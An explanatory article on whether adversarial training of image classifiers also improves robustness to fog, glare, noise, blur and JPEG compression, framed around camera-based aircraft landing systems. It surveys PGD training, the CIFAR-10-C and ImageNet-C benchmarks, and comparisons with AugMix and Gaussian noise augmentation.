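# Does adversarial training make aircraft vision more robust to weather, lighting and sensor degradation?

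## Two kinds of robustness and how each is measured

A vision-based landing system uses a camera and a neural network to find the runway during an approach and estimate the aircraft's position relative to it. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) presents such systems as a backup for when satellite navigation or the airport's instrument landing system drops out. The network has to recognise the runway over a wide range of distances. In *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), a public dataset of runway images, the approach runs from 6,000 metres to 280 metres before the landing threshold.

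Suppose an aircraft uses the same runway detector on two approaches. On the first, fog makes the runway edges hard to see. On the second, the air is clear, but an attacker with access to the image stream has altered the pixels to make the network miss the runway. Each change is too small for a pilot to notice. In *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection*, Li, Angelov and colleagues (2024) tested seven algorithms for such attacks on runway images from the first version of LARD. Fog has had less attention in work on runway images. Bougacha and colleagues restrict LARD 2.0 to optimal weather, partly because some of their image sources cannot render night scenes or bad weather.

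Adversarial training is the best-known defence against the altered pixels. During training, an attack algorithm modifies each image to make the network fail, and the network learns from the modified image. Does a network trained this way also cope better with the fog, or with rain, glare, darkness, a dirty lens, sensor noise and compression? If it does, one training method protects against both attackers and weather. If not, training against attackers may leave the fog problem unchanged or make it worse. The answer depends a good deal on how researchers measure each kind of robustness, and they measure the two quite differently.

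### Norms and the perturbation budget

To a network, an image x is a long list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. An attacker adds a second list of the same length, the perturbation δ. A norm is a rule for expressing the size of δ as a single number, and two norms dominate the field:

- L∞ is the largest change to any single value: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.
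- L2 is the ordinary straight-line length: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …).

The perturbation budget ε is the maximum size of the change an attacker may make to an image. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, sets it at 8/255 in L∞ or 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10's small images, and at 4/255 in L∞ for ImageNet's larger photographs. These limits are meant to be small enough that no change within them alters what the picture shows.

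The two norms permit different changes to an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change all of them at once by up to eight brightness steps (out of 255). With an L2 budget of 0.5, the attacker can change one value by half its range or spread the change evenly, by about 2.3 steps per value. L2 budgets also depend on image size. Spread evenly over a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel LARD 2.0 image, the same 0.5 changes each value by less than a tenth of a step. An L2 figure from a small-image experiment therefore means little for a cockpit camera unless it is rescaled.

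### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the average loss L small, where the loss measures how wrong the network's output is for image x with correct label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

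The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation that most increases the loss for the current weights. The outer minimum is the training, which finds weights that keep the loss low even under such perturbations. E is the average over images and labels.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of useful size, so Mądry and colleagues approximate the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD). For one image, PGD works as follows.

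1. Pick a random starting perturbation δ inside the budget.
2. Feed x + δ through the network, compute the loss, and calculate its gradient with respect to the pixel values. Ordinary training uses the gradient with respect to the weights. This one gives, for each pixel value, the direction of change that makes the error worse.
3. Take a step of size α in that direction. For an L∞ budget, every value moves by exactly α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. For an L2 budget, the whole perturbation moves along the gradient, rescaled to length α.
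4. Project back into the budget. For L∞ this means clipping every entry of δ to lie between −ε and +ε. For L2 it means shrinking δ to length ε if it has grown longer. A further clip keeps the pixel values of x + δ between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and seven steps of size 2, with pixel values on the 0-to-255 scale. The training algorithm then updates the weights as usual, but with the perturbed image and its original, correct label. The next time the image comes up, the weights have changed and the algorithm runs a new attack.

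The attack depends on the weights that training is about to change, so it isn't obvious that this solves the min-max problem. Mądry and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem, which implies that the gradient at the worst perturbation can be used to reduce the worst-case loss. Real networks don't meet the theorem's smoothness condition, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the theorem motivates the method but doesn't prove that it works. They rely on experiments to show that it works in practice.

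Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so training with seven steps takes roughly eight times as much computation as standard training. The fast gradient sign method is a variant that takes a single step of size ε. According to *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021), it only doubles the computation and works about as well as PGD when ε is small. At larger ε, the network sometimes learns to resist the single-step attack but remains defenceless against PGD.

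The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Evaluators can't check every perturbation, so they run an attack and count the images that are still classified correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might cause more errors. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces many inflated scores to PGD's fixed step size and to a loss whose gradient vanishes when the network is very confident. The paper replaces plain PGD with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that includes two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and one attack that needs no gradients. A robust accuracy measured with plain PGD alone may therefore be too high. Certification methods prove that no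 perturbation up to a certain size changes the output, which gives a lower bound that is often far below the true robust accuracy.

### Corruption robustness as an average

Fog has no budget and no target. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define robustness to such degradations with a set C of corruption functions, each of which turns a clean image x into a degraded one, c(x). Writing f for the classifier and P for the probability over test images, the two quantities look like this:

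- Corruption robustness: E over c in C of P( f(c(x)) = y ).
- Adversarial robustness: P( f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ).

The first measure is an average, while the second is a worst case. If a network fails on one in a million random noise patterns of some small size, its accuracy under that noise is close to perfect. But its robust accuracy for perturbations of the same size may be zero, because an attacker needs only one bad pattern per image and can use the gradient to help find it.

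The two definitions also cover different images. An adversarial perturbation stays in a small ball around the clean picture, while Kireev and colleagues point out that corruptions lie very far from it in L2 or L∞ distance. Even the mildest Gaussian noise in the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark has an L2 length of about 2.2, over four times the standard budget of 0.5, and fog can shift large areas of an image by well over eight steps. A worst-case guarantee inside the ball therefore doesn't imply a good average over corruptions, or the reverse. Any transfer between the two depends on what the network learns, and only experiments can establish it.

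### CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich turned their definition into two datasets that nearly all later work uses. Both apply 15 corruptions to existing test images:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise (from the random arrival of light particles) and impulse noise (isolated wrong pixels, as from bit errors).
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
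- Digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 corruptions comes at five severities, which makes 75 degraded copies of every image. ImageNet-C uses photographs in 1,000 categories, and CIFAR-10-C uses small images in ten. The published CIFAR-10-C files, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), contain all 10,000 test images at each severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers to keep the 15 corruptions out of the training data, so that the score reflects how a network handles degradations it was not trained on. Researchers can use four extra corruptions for tuning.

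Researchers combine the 75 results in one of two ways. Corruption accuracy is the plain average over corruptions and severities. The other score, mean corruption error (mCE), first corrects for difficulty. For each corruption it adds up the network's error rates over the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

CE(c) = [sum over s of E(s, c)] ÷ [sum over s of E_AlexNet(s, c)]

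The mCE is the average of the 15 ratios, usually given as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. Relative mCE subtracts the error on clean images first, so it measures how much corruption raises a network's error.

Both averages give all 15 corruption types the same weight. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition, the weights should approximate how often each corruption occurs in the world, but equal weights don't do this for an aircraft. Fog makes up one fifteenth of the score, the same as elastic distortion, and the three noise types together make up a fifth. A training method could help with noise, hurt with fog, and still raise the average.

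Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) reported in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, the first version of their paper, that results on 32 × 32 images do not predict corruption robustness on larger ones. The severity levels also differ, with severity 3 much milder on CIFAR-10-C (small images) than on ImageNet-C (large images). For example, YAMLE, a software library with an adapted copy of the original corruption code, sets JPEG quality between 80 and 40 for small images and between 25 and 7 for large ones.

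### Which flying conditions the benchmarks imitate

*A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) cautions that the two benchmarks do not cover all real-world variation. The gaps are large for aviation. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) points out that the original corruptions ignore how far objects are from the camera, a gap that is not specific to aviation. It introduces a second set of corruptions that accounts for distance and fills some of the other gaps.

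| Condition | Closest match in the 15 corruptions | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | None | Falling rain; an extra corruption, spatter, puts water on the lens |
| Fog | Fog, as a random cloud pattern over the image | Thickening with distance, which Kar and colleagues add |
| Glare | Brightness, which lifts the whole image | A low sun or bright reflection in one part of the frame |
| Night | Noise of the kind that low light produces | Darkness itself; Kar and colleagues add a dark, noisy setting |
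| Lens contamination | Frost, as a photograph of ice laid over the image | Water and mud, which appear only in spatter |
| Compression | JPEG | Video compression, which Kar and colleagues add |

ImageNet-C's fog ignores distance, which matters a lot on an approach. In real fog, the share of an object's light that reaches the camera falls exponentially with distance, so the distant runway fades much more than the ground below the nose. The cloud pattern in ImageNet-C is as likely to obscure the foreground as the runway. Night is the clearest omission, because the brightness corruption in the YAMLE code only brightens images. A good ImageNet-C score is therefore weak evidence of robustness to fog on an approach and almost no evidence of robustness in a night landing.

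### What the networks output

Everything so far assumes a classifier, which takes a whole image and returns one score per category. The category with the highest score is its answer, which is either right or wrong. A detector returns a list of objects, each with a category, a confidence between 0 and 1 and the four coordinates of a box around it. It can miss an object, report one that isn't there, or put the box in the wrong place, and mean average precision (mAP) combines these errors in a single score. A segmentation network assigns a category to every pixel, so it can label most of the runway correctly but get the edges wrong. Landing systems depend on position more than on category. In the design that Bougacha and colleagues follow, a detector draws a box around the runway, a second stage finds the runway's corners inside that box, and a third computes the aircraft's position and attitude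 from the corners. If a corner is a few pixels off, the computed position is wrong even when the system has correctly recognised a runway, and classification accuracy doesn't measure that error. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) applies the same 15 corruptions and five severities to segmentation networks and detectors, but most of the evidence on adversarial training comes from classifiers.

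## Adversarial training and average corruption scores

The first studies to test adversarially trained classifiers on the corruption benchmarks had conflicting results. Hendrycks and Dietterich reported that adversarial logit pairing raised accuracy on Tiny ImageNet-C, a small-image version of ImageNet-C. This defence is adversarial training with an added penalty that pushes the network to give a clean image and its attacked copy similar logits (raw category scores). Ford and colleagues (2019) found a gain on CIFAR-10-C, but in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) found a large loss on ImageNet-C.

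The logit pairing result doesn't show that robustness to attacks brings robustness to corruptions. Rusak and colleagues note that later work found the method does not make networks harder to attack, so its benefit on corruptions must have come from something else.

Rusak and colleagues used ImageNet-C to test networks that other groups had trained against L∞ attacks. Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, from 39.2% to 29.1%, and that of the larger ResNet-152 from 45.0% to 35.0%. Both networks also lost at least ten points when the three noise corruptions were left out. The only gain came from universal adversarial training, which uses a single perturbation for many images. It raised AlexNet's accuracy from 21.1% to 22.2%, but without the noise corruptions AlexNet got slightly worse. Fog and contrast were among the corruptions where accuracy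 fell most.

The adversarially trained ResNet-50 was also much less accurate before any corruption. In the paper's attack tests, it classified 60.5% of clean images correctly, against 75.2% for the standard network, so perhaps the training was too strong for this purpose.

### The effect of budget size

Kireev and colleagues, who saw no consensus in this literature, tested that idea by training a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, at a range of perturbation budgets and measuring each version on CIFAR-10-C. Earlier studies had used public robust networks without adjusting the budget. Standard training gave a corruption accuracy of 74.6%. An L∞ budget of 8/255, the usual choice for security, gave 73.8%, while 1/255 gave 82.7%.

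L2 training did slightly better, with 83.4% at its best budget. Their results for single corruptions show how much the choice of budget matters (all figures are accuracy in percent):

| L2 budget ε | Average of 15 | Fog | Frost | Impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 74.6 | 88.5 | 80.6 | 51.5 |
| 0.01 | 78.2 | 86.7 | 84.4 | 58.7 |
| 0.05 | 81.9 | 80.8 | 87.5 | 66.4 |
| 0.1 | 83.4 | 77.5 | 86.9 | 75.1 |
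| 0.2 | 82.9 | 71.5 | 85.7 | 78.1 |
| 0.5 (usual for security) | 79.4 | 61.5 | 79.7 | 79.7 |
| 1 | 73.7 | 54.1 | 71.5 | 75.0 |

Adversarially trained networks lose less accuracy when images are corrupted, but they are also less accurate on clean images. At a budget of 1/255, clean accuracy fell only from 95.1% to 93.3%, while the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy shrank from 20.5 points to 10.6. At larger budgets, the clean loss grows and eventually cancels the benefit. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a steep drop in clean accuracy for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, from 76.2% with standard training to 72.0% at 1/255 and 63.9% at 4/255.

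Surprisingly, such small budgets help even though most corruptions lie far outside them. Kireev and colleagues suggest that training against the worst direction also moves the network's decision boundary away from the image in other directions. Ford and colleagues had already made that argument for Gaussian noise, and Kireev and colleagues say only that a similar mechanism may apply to other corruptions.

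Protection against attacks, by contrast, does not extend much beyond the training budget. A network trained at 1/255 has the best corruption score but should not be expected to withstand an attack at 8/255. The best network for handling corruption is therefore different from the best one for resisting attacks. In the L2 table, moving from the best corruption budget to the usual security budget worsens the corruption score by 4 points on average and by 16 points in fog.

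Kireev and colleagues chose each budget by its score on the same 15 corruptions they reported, which could inflate the result. As a check, they repeated the selection using only the benchmark's four extra corruptions. This gave the same budgets in every case except L∞ training on larger images, where the score on the 15 corruptions did not change. So the gain is not an artefact of tuning. The check is weaker evidence about fog, because the four extras are speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation, and none of them washes out an image the way fog does. Selecting by fog accuracy alone would give a budget of zero.

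### Results on larger images

The benefit nearly disappears on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth category of ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels. Tuned L2 training raised corruption accuracy from 47.5% to 48.4%, and tuned L∞ training raised it to 47.7%. The L2 gain came entirely from the more severe corruptions. At severity 5, accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.9%, but at severity 1 it fell from 70.9% to 70.1%.

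The ImageNet-100 networks had barely changed from standard ones. The largest L2 budget in the search was 0.2, which is about an eighth of a brightness step per value if spread evenly over the image, so clean accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. The gain of 0.9 points is small enough that repeat runs would matter. Kireev and colleagues report repeat runs for one method on CIFAR-10 (three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points), but not for ImageNet-100. The ImageNet-100 result is probably a better guide than the CIFAR-10 result for a cockpit camera, whose images are larger still.

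A landing system may also use its network's confidence to decide when to ignore the camera. That works only if the confidence is well calibrated, so that about 80% of answers given with 80% confidence are right, for example. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On CIFAR-10-C, tuned L2 training cut this error from 16.6% to 10.5%, and L∞ training cut it to 10.8%. The error kept falling at larger budgets, but partly because the network's confidence became more evenly spread across categories. A network that gives every category equal confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its output can't help the system identify anything.

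Adversarial training did not improve calibration in every test either. On ImageNet-100-C, L2 training lowered calibration error from 10.0% to 9.4%, while L∞ training raised it to 12.4%. On clean CIFAR-10 images, both raised it by about one point.

### Which corruptions produce the gain

The 8.8-point gain from L2 training on CIFAR-10-C is spread very unevenly. Averaging the single-corruption results by group gives:

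- Noise: from 52.9% to 81.6%.
- Blur: from 74.8% to 83.2%.
- Digital: from 79.2% to 82.6%.
- Weather: from 86.3% to 85.8%.

The three noise corruptions account for about two thirds of the gain. Without them, the average improves by 3.7 points.

Kireev and colleagues write that L2 training helps every group, weather included, but their own figures for single corruptions show the weather group getting slightly worse overall. Snow gains 3.8 points and frost 6.3, while fog loses 11.0 and brightness 1.3. In the digital group's average, large gains on JPEG compression and pixelation offset a loss of 12.9 points on contrast.

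AdvProp, a variant of adversarial training, avoids most of the fog loss. It trains on clean and attacked images together but gives each kind its own normalization layers, which rescale the network's internal values. After training, it uses only the layers for clean images. In the same comparison, AdvProp averaged 82.9% on CIFAR-10-C, close to the tuned L2 network. It helped less with noise, scoring 77.0% on Gaussian noise against 83.4% for L2 training. Its fog accuracy was 88.2%, almost the same as with standard training, and its four weather corruptions averaged 88.6%, which makes it the more interesting option for weather, at least on small images. The paper's attack tests don't include AdvProp, so it is unclear how much protection against attacks it keeps.

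### Perceptual distance and data augmentation

Pixel norms are a poor measure of how different two images look. Shifting an image sideways by a pixel can produce a large L2 distance, although a person would hardly notice. Kireev and colleagues therefore also tried a perceptual distance called LPIPS, which compares the internal values, or activations, that two images produce in a network:

d(x, x′)² = sum over l of αₗ ‖φₗ(x) − φₗ(x′)‖₂²

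Here φₗ(x) is the output of layer l for image x, and αₗ is the weight given to that layer. Training against the worst image within a given LPIPS distance is slow because the attack has to find pixel changes whose effects stay within the limit at every layer, and there is no simple formula for projecting an image back within that limit.

Their shortcut, relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), perturbs the activations directly. For each batch of images it works like this:

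1. Run the images through the network and calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and the outputs of several layers.
2. Add to each of these a perturbation along its gradient, scaled to that layer's own L2 limit.
3. Update the weights using the perturbed values and the correct labels.

The shortcut lets RLAT use only one attack step, but it no longer requires that a real image could produce those activations. Training with RLAT on CIFAR-10 took 1.8 hours, compared with 0.8 for standard training, 1.3 for ordinary adversarial training and 9.4 for an earlier LPIPS method.

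RLAT scored a little higher than L2 training on both benchmarks. AugMix, which involves no attack, scored higher still. It applies several chains of simple image operations to a training image and blends the results. An optional consistency term penalizes the network when its predictions differ between versions of the same image. The table shows corruption accuracy, with calibration error in brackets, both in percent.

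| Training | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.6 (16.6) | 47.5 (10.0) |
| L∞, tuned budget | 82.7 (10.8) | 47.7 (12.4) |
| L2, tuned budget | 83.4 (10.5) | 48.4 (9.4) |
| RLAT | 84.1 (9.9) | 48.8 (9.1) |
| AugMix | 86.6 (6.9) | 52.3 (7.5) |
| AugMix and RLAT | 88.5 (4.5) | 54.8 (4.7) |
| AugMix with consistency term | 88.6 (6.5) | 59.3 (1.9) |
| AugMix with consistency term and RLAT | 89.6 (5.4) | 61.1 (1.8) |

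On ImageNet-100-C, AugMix with the consistency term gained 11.8 points, about thirteen times as much as L2 adversarial training. Some of its advantage may come from resembling the test corruptions. Rusak and colleagues point out that one AugMix operation, which reduces the number of colour levels, looks like JPEG compression. But the gap is large, and AugMix barely lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and raises it on ImageNet-100. Adding RLAT to AugMix gained another one to three points, so the two methods are partly complementary. A developer who cared only about average corruption accuracy would start with augmentation and treat adversarial training as optional.

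Even plain Gaussian noise can compete strongly with adversarial training if used correctly. When Kireev and colleagues added noise of one fixed strength to every training image, the network became tuned to that strength and did worse on weaker noise. Random noise with standard deviation σ almost always has an L2 length near σ√d, where d is the number of values in the image. The network is therefore trained only on perturbations of about that length, and training does not control its behaviour closer to the clean image. Adversarial training, whose attack budget covers all perturbations up to a maximum length, did not show this problem. Leaving half of each batch clean largely fixed it for Gaussian noise, raising CIFAR-10-C accuracy from 80.5% to 85.0% and ImageNet-100-C accuracy from 46.7% to 55.2%. Both results beat tuned adversarial training, although the comparison is not quite fair because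 Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions.

### Larger networks and more data

A ResNet-18 is small by current standards, and bigger networks tell a somewhat different story on CIFAR-10-C. The RobustBench leaderboard for that benchmark, whose newest entries date from 2022, includes several large networks trained at the full security budgets:

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy |
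|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | Standard | 94.8 | 73.5 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | L∞, 8/255 | 85.3 | 76.4 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | L∞, 8/255, extra data | 92.2 | 82.8 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | L2, 0.5 | 90.9 | 84.9 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | L2, 0.5, extra data | 95.7 | 88.2 |

The slight loss that Kireev and colleagues saw at 8/255 can be avoided with a larger network and more training images, which raise both clean and corruption accuracy. The comparison is imperfect because the leaderboard has no standard network of the larger size, but size alone probably doesn't explain the gain. When Kireev and colleagues switched from ResNet-18 to the much larger WideResNet-28-10, corruption accuracy with standard training rose by only one point, to 75.6%. Methods built for corruptions still lead the leaderboard, with a top score of 92.8%. RLAT with AugMix is sixth, and the best network trained purely for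 norm-bounded robustness is twelfth.

On full ImageNet the evidence is mostly negative. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, compared 55 networks in work that the *International Journal of Computer Vision* published in 2025. They carried out adversarial training at 4/255 on several architectures and report 100 minus mCE for ImageNet-C, so that higher is better and AlexNet scores 0. A selection of their results:

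| Network | Clean accuracy, standard | Clean accuracy, adversarial | ImageNet-C score, standard | ImageNet-C score, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9 | 66.1 | 23.3 | 15.3 |
| Wide-ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 70.1 | 40.4 | 18.5 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.3 | 78.1 | 55.4 | 40.7 |
| ViT-S | 74.4 | 70.2 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| ViT-B | 75.8 | 73.4 | 34.3 | 36.6 |

ViT-B, a vision transformer, is an exception, and it has the smallest loss of clean accuracy in the table. But its standard version is a weak baseline, because the same architecture scored 57.5 when first trained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of 14 million images.

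The result for ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network, is harder to explain. AlexNet gets about 79% of ImageNet-C images wrong, so a drop of 14.7 on this scale is roughly 12 points of accuracy, about twice what ConvNeXt-L lost on clean images. Adversarial training seems to have made this good network more sensitive to corruption, whereas on CIFAR-10 it made networks less sensitive even where it reduced clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues conclude that, for a given architecture, adversarial robustness trades off against robustness to natural changes.

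Their comparison used a single training budget, so it can't rule out that 1/255 would do better on full ImageNet. Security research still favours the larger budget of 4/255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses four high-performing robust ImageNet classifiers, all trained at 4/255. A developer who downloads one of these for an aircraft camera gets a network whose training budget was chosen to resist attacks.

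Other large comparisons suggest that model size, data and ordinary training choices matter more for robustness to corruptions than adversarial training does. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models on ImageNet-C and five other kinds of image change, none of them a norm-bounded attack. They measured how often a change made a model misclassify an image it had previously got right. This rate fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size and by 3 points for each tenfold increase in training data. Larger models also tended to be trained on more data, so the two effects are hard to separate.

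Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, describe data augmentation as a dominant approach to corruption robustness and warn that findings about adversarial robustness may not apply to corruptions. In their tests, AugMix lowered the mean corruption error (mCE) of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 72.8. A modern training recipe with stronger augmentation and better optimization, but no adversarial training, lowered it to 66.5.

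## Sensor noise, blur and image compression

On CIFAR-10-C, adversarial training helps most with degradations that alter fine detail, such as noise, JPEG compression and pixelation. For noise, the reason is largely geometric. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) showed that a network's errors under random noise are closely linked to its vulnerability to adversarial attacks.

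### From noise errors to adversarial examples

Suppose a network classifies a clean image x correctly and its decision boundary near x is flat, so that every image on the far side is an error. Let d be the L2 distance from x to the boundary. Gaussian noise adds an independent random number with standard deviation σ to every value in the image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it. That part is a single Gaussian number, also with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The error rate μ is the chance that this number exceeds d:

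μ = Φ(−d/σ), and therefore d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

If noise with σ = 0.1 causes errors 1% of the time, the boundary is about 0.23 away, because Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. On a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, the noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √150,528, or about 38.8. A change directly towards the boundary can be about 167 times shorter than that and still cause an error. For a CIFAR-10 image, the ratio is only about 24.

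The formula also suggests why adversarial training with a tiny budget can help against much larger noise. If training moves the boundary back by 0.1, from 0.23 to 0.33, the error rate at σ = 0.1 falls from 1% to about 0.04%. It is harder to get adversarial robustness by training on noise. A network would need an error rate of about three in ten million at σ = 0.1 to put the boundary 0.5 away, which is the usual L2 security budget. Training on noise leaves error rates far above that. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise of σ = 0.15, and it still misclassified 22.5% of test images with that noise.

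The formula is exact only for linear classifiers, and neural networks have curved decision boundaries. To test how well it holds for them, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which each test image had a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, with its nearest errors farther away than its noise results predicted. For such a network, the formula overstates noise tolerance at a given distance from the boundary.

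Single images can also deviate a lot from the formula. For one photograph of a panda, the formula predicted a boundary 0.246 away, based on the noise errors in one wrong category. An attack aimed at that category found an error at 0.189, but an attack that could choose any category found one at 0.024.

A weaker result holds for boundaries of any shape. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if noise causes errors at a rate μ below one half, the median distance from a *noisy* image to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). This bound doesn't limit the distance from the clean image, so a network can resist attacks on clean images and still misclassify many noisy images.

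Adversarial training reduced noise tolerance on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, an adversarially trained network scored 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for a standard one. When random pixels turned black, the scores were 27.5% and 81.4%. The adversarially trained network had apparently learned to threshold each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes but not large ones. Photographs can't be simplified so easily, and adversarial training improved noise tolerance on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

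Because of this link, measuring accuracy in Gaussian noise is also an easy way to check new defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that made gradients useless to an attacker but did not move errors farther from the original images. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise.

### Gaussian noise as a rival training method

If noise and attacks are so closely linked, a developer could train on noise instead of attacks. Ford and colleagues compared Gaussian noise augmentation with adversarial training on CIFAR-10-C, using a Wide-ResNet-28-10. The adversarially trained network came from Mądry and colleagues and used the usual security budget of 8/255. For Gaussian augmentation, Ford and colleagues chose a random noise level for each image, up to a maximum σ. The table shows accuracy in percent for the corruptions relevant to this section.

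| Corruption | Standard | Adversarial | Gaussian, σ up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | 62.8 | 81.8 | 91.1 |
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | 91.8 |
| Impulse noise | 53.3 | 68.8 | 81.5 |
| Defocus blur | 85.5 | 83.5 | 80.0 |
| Glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| Motion blur | 81.2 | 80.5 | 71.6 |
| Zoom blur | 79.9 | 82.8 | 77.2 |
| Gaussian blur | 75.3 | 82.1 | 74.2 |
| Pixelation | 74.0 | 85.3 | 89.0 |
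| JPEG | 77.2 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 |

The average leaves out Gaussian noise, which would favour the network trained on it, but includes fog and contrast, where both methods lose a lot of accuracy. Gaussian augmentation scores higher overall, but only by 0.3 points. With a maximum σ of 0.4, its average falls to 74.7%, below that of standard training.

Adversarial training beats Gaussian augmentation on all five blurs. Most of its advantage over standard training comes from glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels as frosted glass would. On the other four blurs the average gain is 1.8 points, and it does slightly worse than standard training on defocus and motion blur, which are probably the most relevant to a camera on an aircraft.

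Adversarial training helps more with blur when the perturbation budget is small. In tests by Kireev and colleagues, training with an L2 budget of 0.1 raised accuracy on motion blur from 79.1% to 82.3% and on defocus blur from 83.8% to 87.1%. With a budget of 0.5, accuracy rose by less than a point on motion blur and did not improve on defocus blur.

Adversarial training's advantage over Gaussian augmentation on blur also depends on how the noise training is done. When Kireev and colleagues left half of each batch clean, which avoids overfitting to one noise level, Gaussian augmentation averaged 83.3% on the four benchmark blurs, about the same as tuned L2 adversarial training (83.2%). It did better on the three noise corruptions, with 89.8% against 81.6%. So once both methods are tuned, there is little reason to prefer adversarial training for noise or blur alone.

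The geometry above explains noise but not blur, which removes fine detail instead of adding random changes. A plausible explanation is that an attacker can change fine detail within the budget, so adversarial training makes the network rely more on coarser shapes, which blur mostly preserves. Ford and colleagues did not test this, and they describe the relationship for corruptions other than noise as more complicated.

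Other evidence suggests that noise tolerance and blur tolerance can be quite separate. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on noise barely changed accuracy on blurred images, and that fine-tuning on blur barely changed accuracy on noisy ones. Despite the title, this fine-tuning used ordinary corruptions rather than adversarial attacks.

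### What JPEG compression does to an image

JPEG saves space by discarding detail that people hardly notice. The encoder first separates brightness from colour and then does the following:

1. It divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels.
2. It applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the 64 values in a block as 64 coefficients. Each coefficient gives the strength of one wave pattern, from completely flat to alternating at almost every pixel.
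3. It divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result. The steps are generally larger for the finer patterns, so many of those coefficients become zero.

A lower JPEG quality setting uses larger quantization steps. The decoded image loses texture, gains ripples near sharp edges and, at low quality, shows seams between blocks. Pixelation, which shrinks an image and enlarges it again, also removes fine detail.

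Adversarially trained networks handle both well, at least on small images. Kireev and colleagues report these accuracies on CIFAR-10-C, in percent:

| L2 budget ε | JPEG | Pixelation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 79.3 | 76.7 |
| 0.01 | 86.0 | 82.0 |
| 0.1 | 90.2 | 89.9 |
| 0.5 | 86.7 | 86.5 |
| 1 | 81.5 | 81.2 |

Adversarial training beats standard training at every budget, so the gain doesn't depend on careful tuning. At a budget of 0.1, JPEG compression lowers the network's accuracy only 3.4 points below its clean accuracy, compared with 15.8 points for the standard network. One reason may be that JPEG changes the image less than most corruptions do. Its average L2 distance from the clean image is between 1.6 and 2.4, depending on severity, while fog reaches 10.2. But distance can't be the whole explanation, because brightness changes are about as large as fog and lower accuracy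 far less.

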